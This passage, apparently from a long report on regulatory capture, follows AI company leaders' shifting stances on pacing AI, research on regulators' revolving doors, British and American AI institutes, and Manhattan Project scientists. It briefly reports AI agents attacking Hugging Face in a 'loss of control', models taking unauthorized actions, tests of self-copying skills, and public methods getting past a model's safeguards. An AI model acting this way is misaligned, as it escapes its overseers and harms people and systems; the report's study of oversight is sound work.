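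Three days after Lehane's post, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and said two things had convinced him to go further. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

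He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he thought companies should start setting voluntary standards at once rather than wait for legislation. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it wouldn't overtake America during a slowdown.

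Amodei still thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had "made little sense", because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He believed an extra year or two would now be valuable. His change of position is a fairly good example of learning. He named the evidence, outside investigators had published much of it, and it alarmed people who had nothing to gain. People who wanted a pause in 2023 might answer that companies and governments could have used the time to prepare rules, even if researchers had learned little from the models.

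His proposal also had commercial advantages. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The essay itself said that developers could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage. A company near the front has the most to gain from an agreement that slows everyone equally. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto described interpretations of the proposal ranging from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a plan that fell far short of what was needed.

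Marketing alone is a weak explanation, because a company about to sell shares usually avoids telling investors that its industry should grow more slowly, and Trump rejected the idea. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support, but that committed them to little. Musk replied only "Dario is right," though Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.

### Steady drift or response to events

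Some of the later entries in the table show leaders supporting limits, which we wouldn't expect if working near power and money moved them steadily towards their companies' interests. Anthropic resisted the administration over state laws in mid-2025, and both companies asked for stronger rules in 2026. The Hugging Face attack can't fully explain these requests, because the companies' June statements came before it. Faster progress in AI probably mattered as well. The attack seems to have made the new positions more urgent and given the companies a concrete example to cite.

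The record better fits a narrower kind of drift, in which these leaders mostly gave up or opposed limits from 2024 to early 2026 that would bind their own companies but not competitors. Their boldest proposals in 2026 were for limits that would bind every company. There is a respectable reason for this, since a company that stops alone loses more and may achieve less. But a company also gives up little by supporting a general limit until someone enacts it.

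Anthropic's conduct doesn't perfectly fit even this pattern. It admitted evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and later delayed its next large training run. By then it was voluntarily doing some of what it had stopped promising in February. Voluntary restraint is useful, but outsiders can't rely on it as they could on a promise to act under stated conditions.

In November Amodei moved further towards regulation. In the second part of his essay, he outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider duty to pace development. So he hadn't retreated after his company sold its shares, though the two parts appeared only about two months apart. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he hasn't restored his company's 2023 promise to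 stop in circumstances it defined in advance.

Rank-and-file employees may have helped bring about the change. The employees' letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development came out in July, two months before Amodei's first essay. In September, Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. These facts are consistent with staff having persuaded their leaders, but they don't prove it, because the leaders were reacting to the same incidents as their staff.

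## What research on the revolving door found about regulators

Speeches and letters show what company leaders were willing to say, but little about how their staff judge a particular model. Researchers can often see regulators' judgements directly. Public agencies make thousands of decisions a year, and economists have traced some of them to the officials who made them and to the employers those officials joined next. These studies of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, provide some of the best statistical evidence on how an industry influences the people meant to restrain it.

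### Three explanations and what they predict

An official who hopes to work in the industry might go easy on the firms that could hire her, even if none of them offers her a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribery requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can reveal. Firms and officials can exchange jobs for leniency without such an agreement, by following industry norms and observing each other's past behavior.

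A regulator who hopes for a job in industry might just as easily become tougher. A law firm or a bank may want someone who knows the rules thoroughly, and a record of well-run cases is good proof of that. In a variant called regulatory schooling, officials favour complicated rules because firms will later pay for help with them. The harm to the public is needless complexity rather than leniency.

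A regulator who has no plans to leave may still see the world as the industry does. Kwak called this cultural capture, and it should be most common among officials who used to work in the industry or who spend much of their time with people from it.

| | Treatment of a future employer | Treatment of other firms | When the effect should be strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking favour | Lenient | Normal, except for other possible employers | When firms are hiring, and shortly before she leaves |
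| Displaying skill | Tough or accurate | Tough or accurate | When industry jobs are plentiful and reward expertise |
| Sharing the industry's outlook | Lenient | Equally lenient | At any time, whether or not she wants to leave |

An official can do more than one of these things at once. For example, she might be strict with every firm except the one she wants to join, and a study that only averaged her decisions would miss that exception.

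### Favours for a future employer

The strongest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors apply through specialist law firms, which like to hire former examiners and pay them more than the office does. After two years an examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. The office's letters about an application show both the examiner's name and the firm's on the cover page.

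In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked over a million patent applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to that firm. An examiner who normally approved 60 out of 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 out of 100 from her future employer. The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality.

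A high approval rate could have an innocent cause. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared the same examiner's decisions about different firms, because some examiners are generous to everyone. Examiners had little chance to pick out easy applications, since the office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random. It was harder to rule out that a firm hired an examiner because she had happened to approve its patents, or that she had liked the firm all along.

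Several other results point to job-seeking. Examiners granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to firms they never joined if those firms were in the same ZIP code as the one that hired them. This leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find a job, but examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't favour firms near theirs. A general sympathy for patent lawyers wouldn't rise and fall with the job market, so the pattern fits favour-seeking better than a shared outlook. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that examiners and firms needn't have had any explicit understanding, and that the hope of a private job may also make examiners work harder.

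Credit-rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. They aren't regulators, but their analysts face a similar temptation because they often move to firms they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies, so that a real improvement in a firm's finances wouldn't look like a favour. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but there was no sign that they inflated other firms' ratings. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the bias was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

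### Toughness as a display of skill

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to have behaved quite differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms. The researchers measured the lawyers' toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether they referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive personally, which makes influential enemies.

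SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger damages in the cases that involved damages, but their results were otherwise similar to those of their colleagues. A clearer pattern was that the tougher lawyers tended to join firms that had defended more of the cases in the sample. For each additional case the firm had defended, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and the chief executive was 7.4% more likely to face charges.

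Some results also suggested favour-seeking. Lawyers bound for these specialist firms were softer by some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. Such a firm may value connections as much as skill.

The study covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring. An official who wanted to please a defence firm could do so most easily by never filing charges, and the SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops. deHaan and colleagues tested for this indirectly by looking at heavily publicised cases, where officials can hardly avoid filing charges and any leniency should show up in the penalties. They found no such leniency. They had more trouble separating effort from talent. They argued that if talent explained everything, the strong lawyers who left for other kinds of firm should have had tough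 records too, but the specialist firms may have picked the best litigators.

Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2019) found signs of both favour-seeking and displays of skill among the same analysts at the rating agency Moody's. Kempf linked 245 analysts to 24,406 ratings that Moody's issued between 2000 and 2009 on securitized debt (bonds backed by pools of loans such as mortgages). She measured each analyst's accuracy using the corrections that a separate Moody's team later made to ratings that proved wrong. About 27% of the analysts moved to a prestigious investment bank that sold debt Moody's rated, and 13%, or about 32 people, joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

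Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their colleagues were 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks. To test whether the prospect of such a job made people work harder, Kempf followed the same analysts as their chances changed. Their chances rose when banks suddenly needed more staff, and when colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other types of debt left for banks. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, her accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

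General optimism didn't help analysts get hired, but optimism about one bank's deals made a job at that bank more likely. An invented example shows how the two findings are compatible. An analyst inflates her ratings on 4 of the 90 deals she rates for other banks and on 2 of the 10 she rates for her future employer. That is 6 inflated ratings in 100, compared with 8 in 100 for her colleagues, so she is more accurate than they are overall. But she is more than four times as likely to inflate a rating for her future employer as for another bank. ProMarket, a University of Chicago website, reported that Kempf considers it rare for analysts to rate their future employer before they move.

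Her measure of accuracy is also relative, because it compares each analyst with colleagues who rated similar products at the same time. In those years, Moody's gave its highest grades to many mortgage bonds that later collapsed. If the whole agency had grown too optimistic, even its most accurate analyst could have been far too generous. The SEC study has the same limitation, because it compares lawyers only with one another.

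Job moves among American banking regulators don't look like rewards for leniency either. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a professional networking site to collect the careers of 34,064 people who had worked for these regulators, and compared their job moves with the most severe enforcement actions in each state and year, such as orders to stop unsafe practices. More officials left for industry when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if banks hired them in return for leniency. This fits regulatory schooling, because strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable to a bank. Lucca and colleagues acknowledged that such totals can't rule out favours by individuals.

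In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster studied executives of American financial firms between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, its debt fell relative to its size, and the firm-specific swings in its share price shrank by about 7.5% of their average. Fines and enforcement barely changed in the two years before and after the hire. They concluded that any trading of jobs for favours between firms and officials wasn't flagrant. A newer study, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, reports that companies appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after a one-standard-deviation tightening of the rules that applied to them. A company might hire former regulators to help it obey the new rules or get round them, so the timing alone doesn't show why it hired them.

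### Sharing the industry's outlook

Far less research covers people who move from the private sector into regulation. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues noted that banking studies focus almost entirely on regulators who leave for banks, rather than bankers who become supervisors. In a small test of 195 lawyer-case pairings, the SEC study found that lawyers who had come from private law firms were no softer or tougher than the others.

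Dutch financial supervisors are a better test, since about half of them come from the industry. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, sent an anonymous survey to supervisors at the country's two financial regulators. It asked, for example, whether they said "we" rather than "they" when talking about the financial sector. Supervisors who had worked in the sector for longer identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so years in the industry account for about 3% of the variation in how strongly supervisors identified with it. Their identification didn't fade as they spent more time at the regulator.

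Supervisors who identified more with the financial sector rated their own performance somewhat lower. This link disappeared among those who felt strongly attached to their own profession. Veltrop and de Haan therefore suggested that regulators could limit capture by strengthening supervisors' professional identity through training courses and professional associations, instead of trying to keep them away from bankers.

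The survey is weak evidence that a shared outlook makes officials lenient. Its performance questions were about whether supervisors completed their duties adequately, not whether they were lenient with banks. A former banker who misses her old job might do her present one badly without being lenient. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers had to ask respondents how their boss would rate them, and the answers only loosely matched the formal appraisals that some respondents reported. Both authors worked for one of the two regulators they surveyed, though the paper does not portray it favourably.

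*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) compared the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors with their conduct. It found three distinct attitudes that might be called capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the problems that homes had in meeting standards, and not believing in tough enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry were less inclined to be tough. The other two attitudes were more closely associated with hoping for an industry job than with having held one.

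However, these attitudes and career histories explained little about how strictly the inspectors enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on an inspector's situation and isn't a lasting trait she acquires from her background. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, so it could have become more lenient even if no individual inspector changed.

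The inspectors' hopes of working in the industry are also hard to separate from a favorable view of it, because each can encourage the other, and an inspector may not know which came first.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how easily employers can judge someone's work. An SEC lawyer's name is on the public court file, and the defence firms that might hire her face her in court, so they can easily tell whether she is good. Outsiders can later check a credit rating against what the borrower repaid. Borderline patents rarely get this scrutiny, and a generous examiner may never have to defend granting one.

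Examiners also have a lot of discretion. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but according to Tabakovic and Wollmann this is mostly a formality, since supervisors are busy and rejecting a junior's work slows the unit's output. The SEC's cases had more than two lawyers each on average, and other officials had usually decided to bring charges before the trial lawyers took over, so it would have been harder for one lawyer to do a favour unnoticed.

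Toughness also helps regulators get hired later more in some jobs than in others. A firm that defends companies against the SEC loses nothing from an SEC lawyer's past victories over other firms' clients, and it can sell her knowledge of how the agency works. A patent firm gains each time an examiner approves one of its applications, so a strict examiner hurts the firm before it hires her.

Researchers also asked different questions. The patent study compared how the same examiner treated her future employer and other firms, while the SEC study tested whether lawyers who left had been tougher overall. Kempf examined both and found that analysts with better overall records could still favour one bank. Timing also matters. According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of Cornaggia and colleagues' study of analysts found that those who joined a firm they had rated had tended to be tough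 until their last year at the agency.

The studies also differ in how well they separate cause from selection. The patent study does this best, because examiners don't choose their applications and the researchers could compare each examiner with herself. Kempf could use changes in hiring that the analysts hadn't caused. The SEC study had to compare people who left with people who stayed, adjusting for factors such as experience and an elite education. The Dutch survey recorded attitudes and performance at the same time, so it can't show which influenced the other. The evidence is therefore firmer for favour-seeking than for a shared outlook, but this doesn't mean favour-seeking matters more. A favour to a particular firm at a particular time is much easier to find in the data than a belief that everyone in an office has come to hold.

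### How far this applies to AI

People who test AI models make comparable decisions when they call a result alarming or recommend delaying a release. But researchers can't repeat the patent study on AI companies' staff, because the companies seldom publish who recommended what. An outside organization that tests several companies' models could keep the necessary records. If it assigned testers to models at random, it could later check whether those who left for an AI company had been gentler with that company's models than with others. It would need many testers and departures to get a reliable answer.

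Most of the officials in these studies hadn't yet joined the industry, but a safety researcher at an AI company already has, so promotion may be a better comparison than recruitment. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate and not too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. Analysts whose rating changes were more informative to investors were also more likely to be promoted, unless the changes caused large falls in the market. If AI companies promote people in the same way, accuracy will help a safety researcher's chances, but a researcher who correctly warns of many dangers may still be passed over.

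The evidence on officials displaying their skill to future employers is more encouraging. A researcher known for finding serious flaws in models could expect offers from several AI companies, which is a good reason to look hard for flaws. But a company gains most from learning about flaws it can fix before release, and has less reason to reward someone for concluding that it shouldn't build the model at all. The SEC results don't settle whether toughness would extend that far, because they show how hard lawyers pressed cases the agency had already decided to bring, not how willing officials were to bring them.

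Regulatory schooling could also affect safety staff in a way that has little to do with leniency. An expert in writing risk reports and safety policies has better career prospects if companies and governments require more of these documents. She may overrate their value even if she is as worried about AI as ever, and her employer may gladly agree with her if the reports don't slow its work.

Unlike most patent examiners, safety-minded insiders took the job partly to change things. That purpose might protect them, much as professional identity seemed to protect the Dutch supervisors. But those supervisors worked for an agency that exists to check banks, while an AI company's safety researcher works for the company she is trying to restrain.

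The nursing-home study is a reason not to judge insiders by their opinions alone. A researcher may come to like her company and still test its models as strictly as before, or she may keep criticizing it while approving whatever her managers give her. Even a good survey of AI staff would have to be matched with records of their decisions. It would also have to follow the people who left, since the strictest testers may resign first, as the tougher inspectors tended to in Australia.

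## Safety specialists in government AI institutes

Staff at the British and American AI institutes can't order an AI company to do anything, whereas patent examiners can refuse an application and SEC lawyers can take a company to court. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes both institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers that mainly test advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Their staff can advise a company before a release, warn ministers or tell the public, but all of this depends on what companies let them see and what politicians let them publish.

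### How a public agency differs from a company

A specialist who joins one of these institutes gets no shares in the companies whose models she tests, but she is subject to political direction and official secrecy. Politicians set the institute's mandate and can replace its director, and an election may bring to power people who never wanted the institute.

She also needs the companies' cooperation. The American institute examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* The companies share these models voluntarily, and they have reasons to continue, since the testers may catch a flaw before criminals do and refusing would look bad. But depending on access may make government testers cautious about what they publish, as it may for testers at METR.

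The companies a government tester evaluates may also be her next employers. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts are hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty". Short appointments let people work in government without giving up a career in AI. They also mean that many testers will soon be looking for work, and few employers want their skills more than the companies they test. On the other hand, a tester who can easily find a well-paid job can afford to resign if her managers suppress a finding.

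### Britain's change of name

The British institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. Its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had just published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Araujo and colleagues wrote that the institute's dozens of researchers included some of the best AI safety experts in the world.

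In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, where JD Vance, the American vice-president, had warned against excessive regulation.

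Some of the clearest objections came from people who worried about fairness. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's work. Specialists in catastrophic risk had less reason to object, because the government institute kept studying loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the fund's backers, so some of this work depended on the industry for money as well as access.

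Kyle's decision narrowed the institute's remit, but it took away little that these insiders cared about, so their acceptance of it is weak evidence that their views had changed. It would have been stronger evidence if he had kept the work on bias and cancelled the research on loss of control.

### America's change of purpose

The American institute started with much less, about $10 million and around a dozen staff. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign rules and to assess foreign AI systems. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* described the change as a shift in focus from safety to innovation.

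The centre kept testing for cyberattacks and for help with biological and chemical weapons. Its published aim was to measure "demonstrable risks". In 2025 that phrase might have worried someone concerned about loss of control, because most of what she feared hadn't happened yet. A year later she could point to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Representative Jay Obernolte called a "loss of control" at the July 2026 hearing. He said the attack made the centre's work more urgent. His bill to establish the centre in law would give it $20 million a year, though he thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million.

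By then the centre was losing its leaders. Collin Burns, one of the researchers who had left OpenAI by 2024, became director in April 2026 and lost the job after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign when the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July. The administration gave no reason. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the White House also started Gold Eagle that month, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies, and left the centre off the list of participants.

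In the autumn the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Two anonymous former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget was still $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

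Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could politicize the centre's findings or mute them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected that officials weren't explaining decisions of immense public consequence. Others thought working closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, because a president may pay attention to the centre's reports and still not want them published.

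These events look like constraint and possibly selection, since those who remain at the centre can't publish what they find and other people have left. There is no public evidence that the testers changed their minds about AI. A tester who stays to keep warning officials privately may be doing the most useful thing she can, or she may be caught in Thomson's effectiveness trap.

### Moves in both directions

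People have gone back and forth between the companies and government since the institutes began.

| Person | From | To | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | British institute | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | British institute | 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, and OpenAI before that | American institute | 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | American institute | Anthropic | 2025 |
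| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until 2024 | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic | 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | American centre, for four days | 2026 |

Christiano became the American institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit that studied how to test models for dangerous abilities. He was also one of the trustees who can elect directors of Anthropic, but gave up that position to take the government job. Some staff at the institute's parent agency reportedly opposed his appointment because they feared that his ties to the effective altruism movement, which had long warned about extinction from AI, would compromise the agency's objectivity. They worried that the safety community would capture the agency, as some people say environmental groups have captured the environmental regulator.

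Kelly's move is more likely to arouse suspicion. She was the first director of the American institute, which had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. She left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. But in November 2024, while she was still director, the two institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers reported that publicly available methods got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. An official hoping to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that finding, although it did the company limited harm because rival models had the same weakness.

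The job moves alone don't show that anyone favoured a company. Drafts of an institute's reports from before and after an official began discussing a job would be better evidence. As in the patent study, influence would show up as milder treatment of the official's future employer but not of its rivals, without new test results to explain the change. Joint tests offer another check. If American testers were regularly more lenient than British ones towards the same company's models, and only the Americans were about to join that company, the difference would need an explanation.

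Sunak founded the British institute while he was prime minister. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company, and he said he would give his pay to charity. He had left office more than a year before taking the jobs, so he could no longer shape the institute's tests. Serving ministers might still notice that companies hire politicians who have helped them.

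The White House removed Burns entirely during a dispute between the administration and Anthropic. It could have protected the centre's impartiality by keeping him away from tests of the company's models. His removal had little to do with leniency towards industry. An Anthropic researcher who wants to follow him into government must now consider giving up unvested shares for a job that might last less than a week.

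An official with industry ties can be hard on the leading AI companies, which can favour other parts of the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser and later stepped down, called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition, according to Straight Arrow News.

### What policy experts said about industry influence

Policy experts mention hiring less often than several other ways companies influence officials. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These were the most common answers.

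| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and appear at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers who then advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what to reveal and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for expertise and prestige | 7 |
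| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |

Some of the experts didn't consider the revolving door a major issue yet, while others expected it to become one once AI laws were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had industry ties or were interested in an industry job. No expert suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry the way Kwak thought bank regulators had identified with finance.

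Agenda-setting by safety-minded insiders is hard to judge. One expert worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the agenda for regulation, while Karnofsky counted the spread of those policies as a success for safety. Both may be right, because a company that invents a useful safeguard also influences which safeguards officials consider first.

A former congressional staffer made a similar point about the technical advisers that companies sometimes fund for politicians. The staffer thought offices with these advisers were less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This could be a sign of capture, but the advisers may also have shown the offices that some proposals wouldn't work.

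Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy against the public interest, and most of their interviewees didn't think American AI policy had been captured in this sense. The figures count the interviews in which each channel of influence came up and don't measure how strong its effect is. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time, so the companies had no chance to dispute the account. The interviews also took place only months after the institutes began.

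In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) later built a broader classification from earlier research and media coverage. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they found cases of former policymakers advising or joining major AI companies. They also often found that companies broke laws or interpreted them contentiously, and often encountered the argument that regulation stifles innovation. News coverage is good at showing who took which job, but seldom shows whether the job affected an earlier decision.

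Another study gives some reason to doubt that companies simply overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. But the private meetings that Wei's experts described leave no public record, and a company with good access to officials may not need to put its best evidence in public comments.

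### Findings that companies or politicians might not welcome

The British institute has continued to publish findings that could embarrass the companies it depends on. In August and September 2026 it reported that company models had taken unauthorized actions. This is good evidence that its need for access hasn't silenced it. But by then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own and were asking for stronger rules, so the reports were probably less unwelcome than they would have been a year earlier. It would be stronger evidence if the institute publicly disagreed with a company that had declared a model safe to release.

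The American centre published assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The assessments may be sound, but criticising Chinese models does not harm the centre's relations with the American companies that share their models with it, and it suits an administration that wants to stay ahead of China. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

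The American and British institutes were announced in the same month for much the same purpose, and both rely on voluntary access to models from many of the same companies. Britain's has not gone quiet, so this dependence alone probably doesn't explain the American institute's silence. Political control, a small budget and repeated changes of director are more likely reasons. The comparison is imperfect because the leading companies are American and have more influence in Washington than in London. Politicians who suppress a report to protect an American company may also cite national security.

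## Manhattan Project scientists and the nuclear weapons establishment

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Papers Past's *Fear of War* reports that Karl Compton, the president of MIT, called this their chief motive in 1946 and said that many of his scientific friends had hated the idea of using the bomb on Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first American test, yet nearly all the scientists carried on. Equity can't explain why they stayed, because they had no shares in the project.

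### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler wouldn't dare to use one. In early 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the isolated New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the weapon. In a 1985 essay, excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, he described a dinner that March with General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, or words to that effect. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt he was betraying an ally.

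Rotblat still stayed for another nine months. He was unhappy, but he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut to a bomb, as he explained in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave.

The laboratory's intelligence chief then produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could easily disprove the conversations that agents had invented. The intelligence chief admitted the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters had disappeared from a train on the way to New York, and he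 never got it back.

Rotblat learned other scientists' reasons for staying from conversations before and after he left. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists thought the debate about using it should wait until after the test. Some wanted to postpone the debate until the end of the war, because a bomb might save American lives by forcing Japan to surrender. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide.

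Scientists who put off the debate until the test had three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Those who feared for their careers were constrained. The others are harder to classify, because Rotblat didn't say how many people gave each reason or what they had believed when they joined.

Joseph Rotblat is often called the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. But his colleagues heard a false reason for his departure, so the official record might not show whether others left on moral grounds too. Leaving was easier for him than for many others, since he had no family at Los Alamos and could return to the University of Liverpool. He didn't claim to be better than those who stayed, and wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if it happened again.

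### Robert Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, a former pacifist of about 30, ran one of the research groups at Los Alamos. In early 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" meant the bomb). Wilson recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him the meeting would get him into trouble with Army security. Wilson held it anyway and invited Oppenheimer.

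About 20 people came and asked why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would meet in San Francisco that April to found the United Nations, and argued that if they didn't know about the bomb, they would be planning a peace without the most important fact about the next war. The scientists also suspected that the military would keep an untested weapon secret, so they agreed to finish and demonstrate it. In 1982 Wilson called this conclusion a "rationalization".

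The argument was reasonable, since governments can't control a weapon they haven't heard of. But it depended on testing the bomb before the United Nations charter was signed. The delegates signed the charter on 26 June, and the first test didn't take place until 16 July. Nothing in Wilson's account suggests that the group met again to discuss whether it still had a reason to continue.

In the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, Wilson said he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany surrendered, and that he couldn't understand why he hadn't. He said the idea wasn't in the air, and he knew of nobody who had left. Rotblat had left more than four months before the surrender, but he wasn't allowed to explain why. After the war, Wilson refused to do any secret work.

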